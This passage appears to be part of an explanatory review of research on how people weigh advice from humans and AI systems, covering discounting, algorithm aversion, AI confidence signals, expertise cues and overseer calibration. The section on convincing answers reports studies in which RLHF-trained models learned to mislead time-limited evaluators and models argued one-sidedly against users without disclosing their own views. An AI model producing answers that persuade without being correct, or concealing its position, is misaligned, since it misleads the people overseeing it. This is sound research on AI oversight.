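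In one set of simulations, advisors occasionally gave an extreme answer on the wrong side of the truth. When this happened in only 0.6% to 0.9% of cases, the agents evolved to put 70% to 80% of the weight on their own estimates, even though most never met a bad advisor. People in the early experiments weighted their own estimates about as heavily. Similar weights evolved when all advisors were honest but their advice was roughly 30% noisier than the agent's own estimate. Discounting also evolved when agents were equally able and honest but misread one another because they expressed confidence on different scales.

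Even rare bad advice can halve the weight a judge should give an advisor. Suppose an advisor is normally as accurate as the judge, with an error variance of 1, but misses by ten standard deviations, in either direction, 2% of the time. The average squared error of the advice is then 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 100, or about 3. A judge who cannot tell which estimates are bad should give all of the advice a weight of about 25%, which reduces their own average squared error from 1 to 0.75. Splitting the difference every time would leave it at about 1, no better than ignoring the advisor. A judge who could recognize and ignore the bad estimates, and split the difference on the rest, would reduce it to 0.51. Jaquiery's agents couldn't do this, because they had no way to judge whether advice was plausible or learn which advisors to trust.

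People can discount advice they suspect is deceptive. In a small experiment that Jaquiery reports in *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, participants estimated the years of historical events with help from two advisors. He told them that one would always give the best advice it could and that the other might sometimes try to mislead them. A computer generated both advisors' estimates by the same process, and both missed by about eight years on average. Participants gave a weight of 0.60 to advice they rated as honest and 0.18 to advice they rated as deceptive. Even when they rated the advice as honest, they gave it a weight of 0.67 if it came from the "always honest" advisor and 0.48 if it came from the other. This extra caution had no benefit, because the two advisors were equally good. Only 17 people remained in the analysis, and 15 in the last comparison, though an earlier run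 of the same design had similar results.

Watson and Morgan (2024), in *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information*, gave advisors a motive to mislead. Two players answered the same questions in turn, and the second saw either the first player's advice or the first player's actual answer. The payoffs rewarded cooperation, competition or neither. When the players were competing, advice was least honest and the second player was least influenced by the first. Given the choice, second players preferred to see the actual answer. These results support the idea that people adjust to an advisor's incentives, but they don't show that distrust causes the discounting in ordinary experiments, where the advisor gains nothing by lying. Morin and colleagues also note that people in the urn task appear to trust others more when those others know their answers will be public, which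 is the opposite of what we would expect if discounting were a defense against manipulation.

### Advice from algorithms

If people discount advice partly because they distrust other people's motives or competence, they might treat a machine's advice differently. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) reported that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to choose its forecasts over a person's, even when the algorithm was more accurate. They called this algorithm aversion. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that later authors often cite this work as evidence of a general dislike of algorithms. But participants in the 2015 paper's control conditions, who had not seen the algorithm err, chose its forecasts more often than a human's.

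Logg and colleagues gave people identical advice and changed only its stated source. In one experiment, 202 participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph and then heard an estimate of 163 pounds. This was the average guess of 415 people in an earlier study, so the researchers could truthfully attribute it either to people or to a simple algorithm. On average, participants moved their guesses 45% of the way toward the estimate when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from people. The person actually weighed 164 pounds, so almost everyone would have done better to adopt the advice outright.

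Participants also preferred the algorithm when forecasting the popularity of songs and predicting whom a stranger would find attractive. Logg and colleagues asked researchers to guess the result, and the researchers expected the opposite. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on the algorithm less than lay people did and were less accurate as a result. Himmelstein and Budescu reanalyzed the data with the dual hurdle model and found that the algorithm label made people more likely to adopt the advice outright, but had no comparable effect on how far they moved toward it when they compromised.

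Studies disagree partly because they test different kinds of tasks. *AI Aversion or Appreciation*, a 2025 meta-analysis of more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, sorted decisions by whether people see AI as more capable than humans at the task and whether the task seems to call for attention to someone's individual circumstances. People preferred AI only when it seemed more capable and the task didn't seem to need such attention. MIT's business school gives forecasting a product's sales and estimating a painting's age as examples. With outliers removed, people preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations when both conditions held. In the other three combinations, they preferred humans by 0.36 to 0.47.

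The studies behind these figures date from 2000 to 2022, so they mostly predate public use of capable language models. Many measured attitudes, such as whether people would be comfortable with an AI's decision, but a person can dislike a system and still follow it. Another meta-analysis, by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), found an average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations in consumer research. They describe this aversion as changing quickly and often an artifact of research methods.

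*Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems* (Darrah, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered studies that tried to reproduce algorithm aversion in the judge-advisor design and test whether mixing human and algorithmic advice would reduce it. Participants received feedback showing that the algorithm was good but imperfect, which should have produced aversion. Instead, they discounted the same advice less when they believed an algorithm had produced at least part of it. This may not contradict the 2015 result, because choosing between forecasters is a different decision from adjusting an estimate. Someone who has lost some confidence in an algorithm might refuse to let it make the whole decision but still adjust their own estimate toward its answer.

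What people think of an AI advisor can also differ from what they do with its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to an AI chatbot, talking to another person, or getting no advice. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, and also as more sycophantic. The chatbots offered more facts and explained their recommendations more often. But donations did not differ between the three groups.

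### A forecasting experiment with two AI advisors

Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, studied people who receive advice from an employer's AI system and can also consult a personal AI assistant. In a university course assignment, 69 participants played city managers and forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a grant program. The researchers labeled the advice as coming from an enterprise AI, a personal AI or a human expert, but they had written all the numbers in advance and used no live AI.

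Liu and Sinchaisri measured reliance by fitting a single weight to all the forecasts made with each advisor. The weights were 0.65 for the enterprise AI, 0.55 for the personal AI and 0.55 for the human expert, which suggests that participants discounted AI advice little or not at all. The more usual method, which calculates a weight for each forecast and then averages them, gives 0.38, 0.41 and 0.44. The enterprise AI then has the lowest weight instead of the highest, and both AI weights are close to the 0.39 that Bailey and colleagues found for advice in general.

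The two methods differ because the fitted weight counts a forecast more heavily when the advice is far from the person's initial estimate. Suppose someone ignores advice 10 units away and moves 80 units toward advice 100 units away. Their weights are 0 and 0.8, which average 0.4, but the fitted weight is 0.79. In the experiment, participants apparently moved a larger share of the way toward the advice when they disagreed with it more. Neither method shows that people favored one source over another. The confidence intervals for the fitted weights are wide (0.42 to 0.79 for the enterprise AI), and each advisor appeared on different tasks in a fixed order.

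In some rounds, both AI advisors gave recommendations. Liu and Sinchaisri set the enterprise AI's number to miss the truth by as much as the personal AI's, but in the opposite direction, so averaging the two would have given the exact answer. Participants still missed by 24.9 units on average, and by a rough calculation, most of that error came from holding on to their initial forecasts. They missed by 30.3 with ordinary advice from the enterprise AI, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

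The experiment also measured whether people looked at the advice. In ten rounds, participants could see the personal AI's recommendation only by typing a code before time ran out. They saw it in 51% of the rounds with a four-character code and 25% with a ten-character code, partly because many attempts failed. Twenty of the 69 participants never saw it, and three saw it every time. An overseer who doesn't open an AI system's report has ignored its advice completely, but a study that calculates the weight of advice only from people who saw it will leave that overseer out.

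### Fault or safeguard

Discounting an honest peer's advice is a mistake, and usually a worse one when the advisor is an honest AI system that is much more accurate than the person it advises. Discounting is easier to justify as a safeguard when bad advice is rare but very harmful and the overseer can't recognize it. Some AI systems could give such advice, particularly those whose training rewarded them for winning approval. But discounting all advice equally reduces the benefit of good advice as well as the harm from bad advice.

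An invented example shows how little the average weight reveals. An overseer makes ten estimates, each 50 units too high. An AI system then gives eight recommendations that are exactly right and two that are 150 units too high. The table shows three overseers who each have an average weight of 0.4.

| Overseer | Weight on right advice | Weight on wrong advice | Average final error |
|---|---|---|---|
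| Treats all advice alike | 0.4 | 0.4 | 42 |
| Ignores the wrong advice | 0.5 | 0 | 30 |
| Finds the wrong advice more convincing | 0.25 | 1 | 60 |

The third overseer would have been better off without the AI system. Someone who adopted every recommendation would have a weight of 1 and an average error of 30, the same as the overseer who ignored the wrong advice. Discounting helps only when people discount bad advice more heavily than good advice, and there is limited evidence that they do. Participants in the basketball experiment took more advice from better advisors, but they had feedback on past accuracy. Bailey and colleagues could not properly test whether weight increases with actual accuracy, because they could code accuracy for only 35% of their effect sizes.

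The weight of advice also doesn't measure changes in confidence. A judge who estimates 100 kilometers, hears 102 and stays at 100 has a weight of 0, but may now be much surer of the answer. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* therefore proposes measuring how advice changes both people's best guess and the probabilities they assign to all possible answers. Advice that leaves an overseer's estimate unchanged can still stop them from sending a doubtful case to someone else for a second opinion.

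## How judges read an advisor's expertise

How much weight advice deserves depends on the advisor's accuracy, which a judge usually can't observe. Judges instead rely on expertise cues, meaning anything they use to infer how good an advisor is, such as a job title, a record of past answers, a confident tone, or agreement with what they already believed. A cue that stays the same from one answer to the next, like a job title, can help a judge decide how much to rely on the advisor overall, but only a cue that varies between answers can help the judge pick out the wrong answers.

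### Labels and track records

The simplest cue to an advisor's expertise is a label. In the experiments that Bailey and colleagues pooled, some researchers introduced the advisor as a novice or an expert, and others just as another participant. Judges moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the description suggested a low-quality advisor, 37% when it was neutral, and 48% when it suggested a high-quality one. If errors are independent, moving 48% of the way is right for an advisor slightly less accurate than the judge. So even when the description suggested an expert, judges on average treated the advisor as no more accurate than themselves.

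When the label describing an advisor's expertise doesn't match its advice, judges give accurate advice too little weight or inaccurate advice too much. A developer can introduce a chatbot as a medical expert without improving any of its answers.

A track record is harder to fake, but people don't weigh the good and bad advice in it equally. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, measured how much weight people gave to advice and how much they would pay for it. Judges quickly formed an opinion of an advisor and then revised it asymmetrically, which implies that a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. One proposed reason is that judges care more about the risk of bad advice than the benefit of good advice, so they treat a mediocre advisor much like a bad one.

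This caution is a poor way to estimate accuracy from a short record. Suppose an advisor is right either 90% or 60% of the time, and a judge sees five answers, one of them wrong. The better advisor makes exactly one error in five answers about 33% of the time, and the worse advisor about 26% of the time. The record is therefore slight evidence that the advisor is the better one, and a judge who stops listening after the first mistake has misread it.

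Counting how often an advisor is right can also mislead when some errors are worse than others. *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions* reports five preregistered studies with 1,351 participants. In four of them, people repeatedly chose between lotteries whose odds they didn't know. A person and an algorithm advised them, and the two could disagree. Participants learned to prefer whichever advisor favored the option that was better most of the time, even when that option was worse on average. This often overturned their initial preference for a human or an algorithm.

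Suppose an advisor recommends a bet that wins $1 nine times in ten and loses $20 the tenth time. The advice looks right 90% of the time, but it loses an average of $1.10 per bet. An AI system that is usually helpful and occasionally disastrous could earn a good reputation in the same way.

### Stated confidence and silence

People also tend to assume that a confident advisor knows more, a habit known as the confidence heuristic. It works if the advisor is more confident when right than when wrong. If an AI system is right 66% of the time and always reports 66% confidence, its reports match its overall accuracy but don't help anyone tell which answers are wrong.

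In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) tested how much this matters. They showed 110 people three-second animations of colored dots and asked which of four colors was most common. In each of 100 trials, participants answered, saw an AI's answer with a confidence score from 0 to 100, could change their own answer, and then learned the right one. Four groups had AIs that were right 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Li and Steyvers measured this separation as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A fifth group had a less accurate AI with excellent separation.

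They also derived how well an ideal judge would do. Let $a$ be the AI's accuracy, $h$ the judge's own accuracy, and $s$ the distance between the AI's average confidence when right and when wrong, in standard deviations on a log-odds scale. The ideal judge adopts the AI's answer only when its confidence is high enough to make it more likely to be right than the judge. Final accuracy is then

$$a\,[1-\Phi(r)] + h\,[a\,\Phi(r)+(1-a)\,\Phi(r+s)], \qquad r=\frac{\mathrm{logit}(h)-\mathrm{logit}(a)}{s}-\frac{s}{2}$$

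Here $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a bell curve below $x$, and $\mathrm{logit}(p)$ is the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. The first term counts the right answers the judge adopts from the AI, and the second counts the questions the judge gets right by keeping their own answer. The last column of the table applies this formula to each group's initial accuracy. In the first row, confidence carries no information, so the ideal judge always follows the AI.

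| AI accuracy | Separation | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice | Ideal judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Participants came close to the ideal in every group. The AI that was right only 55% of the time helped them as much as the best of the others, because they could tell when to ignore it. In most experiments on AI advice, people are much worse at telling good advice from bad. One likely reason for the difference is the feedback, which let participants learn how much to trust a score of 80. The ideal in the table isn't a strict ceiling, because it assumes that the judge is equally likely to be right on every question. Real participants knew that some of their answers were guesses, and could have used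 that knowledge too.

A confidence score helps less when the AI is far more accurate than the overseer. If the overseer alone is right 55% of the time and the AI is right 95% of the time, the formula gives a final accuracy of 95.0% at a separation of 0.76, which is no better than the AI alone. Even at 0.99, it gives only 96.9%. The overseer can identify many doubtful answers but can't replace them with much better ones. Li and Steyvers suggest that a confidence signal would be more useful to someone who could take those cases to another person or AI.

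An AI can decline to answer instead of reporting low confidence. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) studied how people respond to this. Its 455 participants made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or a retirement plan, and received no feedback. One group always got advice. The other group was told that the AI would advise when its input was judged beneficial, and saw "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions. The researchers actually chose those two decisions at random, and all the advice that either group received was sound. They compared how often people in each group switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, where both groups received advice.

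Among the 115 participants who rated their financial skills highest, acceptance was 38.2% with constant advice and 53.3% with the selective AI. Among everyone else, it was 73.4% and 68.1%, a drop that was not statistically significant in the main model. The two effects differed significantly. Self-rated skill predicted how people responded, but accuracy on the questions did not.

Self-rated experts showed no sign of greater confidence in the selective AI's recommendations, so the increase probably didn't come from its silences making it seem more credible when it spoke. They reported less mental effort, and Wolczynski and colleagues argue that constant advice tires them. But in the researchers' statistical model, lower effort accounts for only about 2 percentage points of the 15-point increase, which leaves most of it unexplained. The selective AI also seems to have prevented a decline in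 trust more than it created new trust. When self-rated experts had first chosen a poor option, those with constant advice accepted the AI's correction 57% of the time early on and 41% later, while those with the selective AI went from 61% to 67%.

The silences were random, so they carried no information about the quality of the advice. An AI that stayed silent only when it was likely to be wrong would also give better advice on average when it did speak, but this experiment didn't test whether people would notice.

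### Agreement with the judge's own opinion

Many judges use their own opinion to evaluate the advisor's. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked students for the dates of historical events, then showed them estimates from other students that were close to their own, moderately far away, or very far away. The half of the judges whose initial answers were more accurate gave the advice weights of 0.33, 0.27 and 0.17 as the distance grew. The less accurate half gave it 0.44, 0.53 and 0.49, with no clear trend.

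In another experiment, Yaniv generated the advice by adding or subtracting a fixed number of years, so that half of it pointed toward the truth and half away from it. When the advice was 70 to 75 years from a judge's own answer, the more accurate judges gave it a weight of 0.27 if it pointed toward the truth and 0.18 if it pointed away. The less accurate judges gave it 0.29 and 0.34, so they relied slightly more on the advice that pointed away from the truth. The differences are small, but they suggest that rejecting distant advice works better for people who know the subject.

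How much a disagreement should count against the advisor depends on who is more likely to be wrong. If the judge's and advisor's errors are independent and follow bell curves, the judge's error accounts, on average, for a share of the gap between their answers equal to the best weight to put on the advice. When the variance of the judge's errors is ten times that of the advisor's, that share is 91%, so a surprising answer from the advisor is mostly evidence that the judge was wrong. A large gap is a good reason to doubt such an advisor only if it occasionally makes wild errors that the judge wouldn't make, as some AI systems do.

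Judges also compare an advisor's values with their own. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values and used the scores to work out which decision each person's values favored in dilemmas such as whether to attend a friend's birthday party or prepare for a work presentation. Each participant then read three AI advisors' replies to eight dilemmas. One advisor recommended the favored decision for reasons the person valued, another recommended it for other reasons, and the third gave reasons the person valued but recommended the opposite decision.

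When asked which advisor they would consult on a similar dilemma, participants most often chose the one that shared their reasons but recommended the opposite decision (40%), followed by the one that matched both their reasons and their decision (31%) and the one that matched only their decision (29%). Participants then chose advisors for new tasks, such as responding to an apology or screening job candidates, without seeing what the advisors would say. Compared with their earlier choices, the balance shifted by 12.9 percentage points from the advisor that matched only their reasons toward the one that matched both. This erased the earlier preference but did not create a reliable new one.

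The shift suggests that people may care more about an advisor's likely decisions when they can't inspect each answer. However, Park and colleagues inferred the favored decisions from the questionnaire rather than asking participants what they would do, so some of the "opposite" recommendations may have been what participants wanted. Because the dilemmas had no right answers, the experiment also can't show whether people would choose an agreeable advisor over an accurate one.

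### Why superior skill is hard to recognize

Judging advice against one's own opinion works poorly when one knows little about the subject. In *Dunning Kruger Effect*, the psychologist David Dunning argues that gaps in people's knowledge lead them to make mistakes and also prevent them from noticing when they are wrong or when someone else has chosen more wisely. *On Identifying Human Capital*, a review of related research, calls this the problem of the "flawed evaluator" and suggests that organizations have trouble recognizing their most expert members and the best advice.

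A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a judge grades an advisor's yes/no answers against their own. If the judge is right with probability $h$, the advisor is right with probability $a$, and their errors are independent, the advisor's answers will match the judge's with probability

$$ah + (1-a)(1-h)$$

The match includes questions where both are wrong. The table compares how a perfect advisor and a mediocre one would look to judges of different ability.

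| Judge's accuracy | Apparent accuracy of an advisor who is always right | Apparent accuracy of an advisor who is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 58% |
| 60% | 60% | 52% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

The advisors actually differ by 40 percentage points. The best judge perceives a difference of 32 points, the second perceives 8, and the one who guesses perceives none. An advisor who shares all of the judge's mistakes would appear to be right every time.

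### Goldman's novice and two experts

Someone who can't judge an answer can still try to judge the expertise of the person giving it. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a novice with no usable opinion of their own could justifiably trust one of two experts who disagree. He considered five sources of evidence, namely the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals such as credentials, signs of bias, and track records. Goldman was writing about people, so applying his analysis to AI advisors, as this section does below, is an inference.

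Arguments help directly when the novice can check the premises and see that they support the conclusion. A novice can't evaluate much of an expert's argument, so Goldman also considered an indirect use. If one expert keeps rebutting the other's points and is never rebutted, the novice may infer that this expert knows more. A quick, smooth reply could also be a sign of mastery, but Goldman warned that skilled debaters and coached witnesses can reply that way without mastering the subject. A language model writes quickly and smoothly whether or not its answer is right, so an overseer can infer almost nothing from its fluency but can still use the steps they are able to check.

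Agreement among experts is weaker evidence than it looks. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Counting the followers adds nothing, even if every one of them is as reliable as the guru. Suppose experts $X$ and $Y$ both accept a claim $H$. The two opinions together multiply the odds that $H$ is true by

$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)}\times\frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

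The second fraction is $Y$'s contribution, and it equals 1 if $Y$ is as likely to agree with $X$ when $X$ is wrong as when $X$ is right. Two AI systems that learned from similar data may come close to this. If $H$ starts at even odds and the first system is right 90% of the time on yes/no questions, its verdict for $H$ raises the probability of $H$ to 90%. Agreement from a second system with the same accuracy and independent errors would raise it to 98.8%. But if the second system agrees with the first 95% of the time when the first is right and 80% of the time when it is wrong, its agreement raises the probability only to 91.4%.

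Credentials depend on the judgment of whoever awards them. The nearest equivalent for an AI system is a benchmark score, which is informative if the benchmark's answers are correct and its questions resemble the overseer's. Evidence of bias is often easier to get. Goldman cites a comparison of cancer drug studies in which 38% of those sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Similarly, an overseer can know that training on human ratings rewards an AI for answers people like. This is a reason for general caution, but it doesn't show which of two answers is wrong.

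Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best evidence of expertise. He argued that a novice who can't answer a question now may be able to check an expert's answer later. Few people can calculate whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone standing there on that day will be able to tell. Likewise, a car owner who couldn't have diagnosed a fault can see that the car runs after the repair. An expert who is repeatedly right about such things, especially when there were many possible answers, probably has knowledge that the novice lacks.

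Checking an advisor's past answers works best when the advisor is an AI. A model can answer hundreds of questions in an afternoon, and an overseer can verify many of the answers by running a program or waiting for an event. But this method also has weaknesses that matter less with people. A developer may replace the model with a new version, or the model may have seen the answers to old questions in training. Success on questions that people can check also doesn't guarantee success on those they can't. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic about the whole approach and argues for giving up the search for a solution.

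### Convincing answers without the quality behind them

Some cues have nothing to do with accuracy. *Trust is a two way street*, for instance, studies whether advisors become more persuasive by showing trust in the person they advise. An AI system can learn to produce any cue that raters reward. In an early demonstration, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models on human feedback, without instructing them to mislead anyone, and had people with limited time evaluate their answers to reading comprehension and programming questions. Training made the answers more convincing but not correct more often. Evaluators' approval rate for wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming ones.

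In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) studied questions with no correct answer. They forced six language models to pick a side on each of 220 contested questions, from student debt cancellation to software design. In fresh conversations, they then asked the models to argue for a stated side or to help a user who leaned one way. Two other language models scored the replies.

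When asked to argue for a side, all six models backed it almost as strongly as the scale allowed, with hardly any trace of the side they had picked on their own. A one-sided argument from such a model is therefore poor evidence of what it would conclude if forced to choose. The models' own positions did show when a user raised a question and mentioned which way they leaned. If the user leaned against the model's side, the reply criticized the user's position one-sidedly 46% of the time, compared with 16% if the user leaned the same way. In 85% of these critical replies, the model didn't disclose a view of its own.

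Claude Sonnet 5 disclosed a view in 42% of its critical replies and Muse Glimmer 30B in none, so an overseer who learned to expect disclosure from one would be misled by the other. Pradhan and colleagues measured what the models wrote, not whether it changed anyone's mind, so the practical effect of the tilt is unknown. They also trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of Ministral 14B, which followed users' political leanings almost perfectly. The classifier identified the model's own side with 88% accuracy, against a baseline of 53%, but most overseers have no access to such a tool.

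### Reading habits that should predict good oversight

Goldman's argument and the dot experiment both support checking the advisor on questions with verifiable answers. The number of checks matters, because an overseer who has seen 20 right answers in a row knows much less about the AI's reliability than the perfect record suggests. An AI that is wrong 14% of the time will still get 20 in a row right about once in twenty attempts. A run of 100 right answers is equally unlikely from an AI that is wrong 3% of the time.

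Splitting the record by the AI's stated confidence can also show which answers to doubt. Suppose an overseer checks 100 answers and finds that 69 of the 70 confident ones are right, along with 21 of the 30 hesitant ones. The AI is 90% accurate overall, but nine of its ten errors are among the hesitant answers, so the overseer should spend most of their time on those. Li and Steyvers measured the benefit of a confidence signal that tracks correctness, in a task with immediate feedback. It is an inference that overseers who keep such records on their own catch more errors.

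A good overseer should also give the same verdict on an answer when only its polish changes. Wen and colleagues found an increase in approved errors, which is consistent with evaluators relying on how convincing an answer seems, but this doesn't show that people who resist polish make better raters. Researchers could test that by rewriting right and wrong answers in plain and polished styles, then checking whether raters who are less swayed by style catch more errors on other questions.

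An overseer can ask for the strongest case on each side of a contested question in separate conversations, since all six models in the study by Pradhan and colleagues would argue either side. When a much more accurate advisor gives a surprising answer, the overseer should recheck their own reasoning before rejecting the answer. Both habits follow from evidence on how models and errors behave, but the experiments described here didn't measure whether people with these habits oversee AI systems better.

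## Knowing how accurate one is oneself

On a yes/no question, a person who disagrees with an AI system should adopt its answer when it is more likely to be right than they are. To judge this, they need to estimate both the system's accuracy and their own. Someone who is right 65% of the time but believes the figure is 85% will overrule a system that is right 75% of the time, even if they have estimated the system's accuracy correctly. They will then be ten percentage points less accurate than if they had adopted its answers.

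### Calibration and metacognitive sensitivity

Metacognition is a person's knowledge of their own thinking. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) distinguishes two parts of it that researchers often confuse. Calibration is how closely someone's average confidence matches their accuracy. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well their confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones.

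In an invented example, Ana, Ben and Carl each answer 100 yes/no questions and get 70 right. Ana reports 70% confidence every time. Ben reports 90% on half of the questions, where he gets 45 of 50 right, and 50% on the other half, where he gets 25 right. Carl reports 90% every time. Ana and Ben are both perfectly calibrated, because their accuracy matches their confidence at each level they report, but only Ben can tell which of his answers to doubt. The table shows what happens if all three know the accuracy of an AI system, which is the same on every question, and adopt the system's answer whenever its accuracy exceeds their confidence.

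| | Average confidence | Accuracy alone | With an AI that is right 75% of the time | With an AI that is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70% | 70% | 75% | 95% |
| Ben | 70% | 70% | 82.5% | 95% |
| Carl | 90% | 70% | 70% | 95% |

With the weaker system, Ana gains from calibration, and Ben gains more because he also has sensitivity. With the stronger one, all three should always defer, so their differences in self-knowledge no longer matter.

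The separation measure that Li and Steyvers used for an AI's confidence also works for a person's. With ties counted as half, Ana scores 0.5, the same as chance, and Ben scores 0.74. Fleming and Lau point out that the score depends partly on skill. Someone who is guessing can't tell the lucky guesses from the unlucky ones, so their sensitivity is zero. Fleming and Lau therefore also define metacognitive efficiency, which compares a person's sensitivity with the most their skill would allow. An overseer who can only guess at the answers has no sensitivity, but they can still be calibrated if they admit that they are guessing.

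### An experiment on guessing ages

Caplin, Deming and colleagues, in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (2024; published in *Management Science* in 2026), tested whether calibrated people gain more from an AI advisor. They recruited 732 people online in the United States, who looked at 160 photographs of faces and estimated the probability that each person was over 21. Half of the people pictured were 16 to 19, and half were 23 to 26. Of the participants, 493 saw an AI model's estimate for half of the photographs, and the other 239 never saw one. The researchers told the first group that the model was better than the average person but worse than the best. The model was more accurate than about 94% of people working alone. Participants got no feedback on their answers, but a possible $5 bonus rewarded honest probabilities.

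Caplin and colleagues measured ability and calibration on the photographs that participants judged without AI. Ability was the share of correct verdicts, with any probability above 50% counting as "over 21". A probability of 20% therefore counted as a verdict of "under 21" with 80% confidence. The calibration score was

$$-\,\lvert\text{average confidence} - \text{accuracy}\rvert$$

so a perfectly calibrated person scores 0 and everyone else scores below it. This score ignores sensitivity, and Ana and Ben would both get 0. About 80% of participants were overconfident, and average confidence exceeded average accuracy by 10.6 percentage points.

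The AI raised accuracy by 6.9 points, from 65.5%. In an analysis of both traits together, people one standard deviation higher in ability gained 2.2 points less from the AI, probably because they had less room to improve. People one standard deviation better in calibration gained 1.4 points more, about a fifth of the average gain. The next table shows the gains these estimates imply, in percentage points, for people one standard deviation above or below average on each trait.

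| | Poorly calibrated | Well calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Low ability | 7.0 | 9.7 |
| High ability | 2.7 | 5.4 |

Calibration did not predict accuracy among people without AI, so it is probably not just another measure of ability. Adding a short intelligence test to the analysis hardly changed the result, and correcting for measurement error made it slightly larger. But Caplin and colleagues randomly assigned only the AI, not calibration. Careful people might be better calibrated and also attend more closely to advice, in which case improving someone's calibration would help less than these figures suggest.

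The researchers also estimated how calibration affects inequality between participants, measured as the gap in accuracy between people at the 25th and 75th percentiles. The gap was 5.8 points without AI and 3.9 with it, a reduction of 34%. If everyone had been perfectly calibrated, they estimate that the AI would have narrowed it to 2.3 points, a reduction of 61%. The extra reduction comes from people of low ability, who have the most to gain from the AI but also tend to be the worst calibrated. The 2.3-point estimate is a projection from the regression and assumes that calibration causes the larger gains.

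Even with the AI's help, 68% of participants did worse than they would have done by copying it. The study's online appendix helps explain why. On the roughly 76% of photographs that the AI got right, Caplin and colleagues found that seeing its estimates raised people's accuracy from 70% to 84%. On the rest, it lowered their accuracy from 53% to 36%. If each verdict counts as agreeing or disagreeing with the AI, $d'$, which measures how well people distinguished the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, is about 0.6 whether or not they saw its estimates. Seeing the estimates made people agree with the AI more often, but no more selectively.

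For each standard deviation of overconfidence, people gained 2.5 points less from the AI when it was right. They may have resisted it better when it was wrong, by 1.9 points, but the estimate is imprecise enough that the true difference could be zero. Calibration seems to help mainly by correcting response bias, because calibrated people are more willing to accept advice that is usually right. The experiment gives no evidence that they are better at spotting the AI's mistakes.

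### Two analyses of the same radiologists

Judging ages from photographs takes no training, so Martin (2026), who also co-wrote the original study, looked for the same pattern among professionals in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*. The paper uses public data from an experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, in which 227 radiologists examined chest X-rays with and without AI predictions and estimated the probability of each of 15 findings, such as a rib fracture or a collapsed lung. The average judgment of five expert radiologists served as the correct answer. Average accuracy was 90.09% without AI and 90.61% with it, a gain of only 0.52 percentage points.

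Martin estimated how this gain varied with each radiologist's unaided accuracy and calibration, first separately and then together. The figures are in percentage points per standard deviation of each trait.

| Traits in the model | Accuracy | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | −0.339 (p = 0.052) | |
| Calibration only | | −0.009 (p = 0.96) |
| Both | −0.685 (p = 0.005) | +0.493 (p = 0.026) |

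Calibration alone does not predict how much a radiologist gains from AI, but among radiologists of similar accuracy, those who are better calibrated gain more. The likely reason is that accurate radiologists also tend to be better calibrated, with a correlation of roughly 0.7 inferred from the figures. Because accuracy goes with smaller gains and calibration with larger ones, the two associations offset each other when a model includes only one of the traits. A hospital that gave AI to its best-calibrated radiologists without considering their accuracy should not expect larger gains than from choosing radiologists at random.

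The result for calibration is also fragile. Martin reports fifteen alternative analyses, and calibration loses significance at the 5% level in nine of them. Two of the nine narrowly miss significance, one giving each radiologist equal weight (p = 0.054) and the other using only cases read without the patient's clinical history (p = 0.063). In cases read with the history, p is 0.24. Replacing the calibration score with signed overconfidence gives p = 0.12, and using a standard measure that compares stated probabilities with how often findings were present gives p = 0.24.

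The data combine three experimental designs. Calibration is not significant in the first alone (0.17), the second alone (0.30) or those two together (0.13). It is significant in the third alone, but the 35 radiologists in that design saw the AI's predictions on a second look at the same cases. Some of their improvement may therefore come from looking twice. Calibration is also not significant in the ninth analysis, which covers a subset of 140 radiologists (0.25). Several of these samples are small, and in all fifteen analyses the estimate is that better-calibrated radiologists gain more. Still, Martin did not preregister the analysis, and an independent test on new radiologists would be much stronger evidence.

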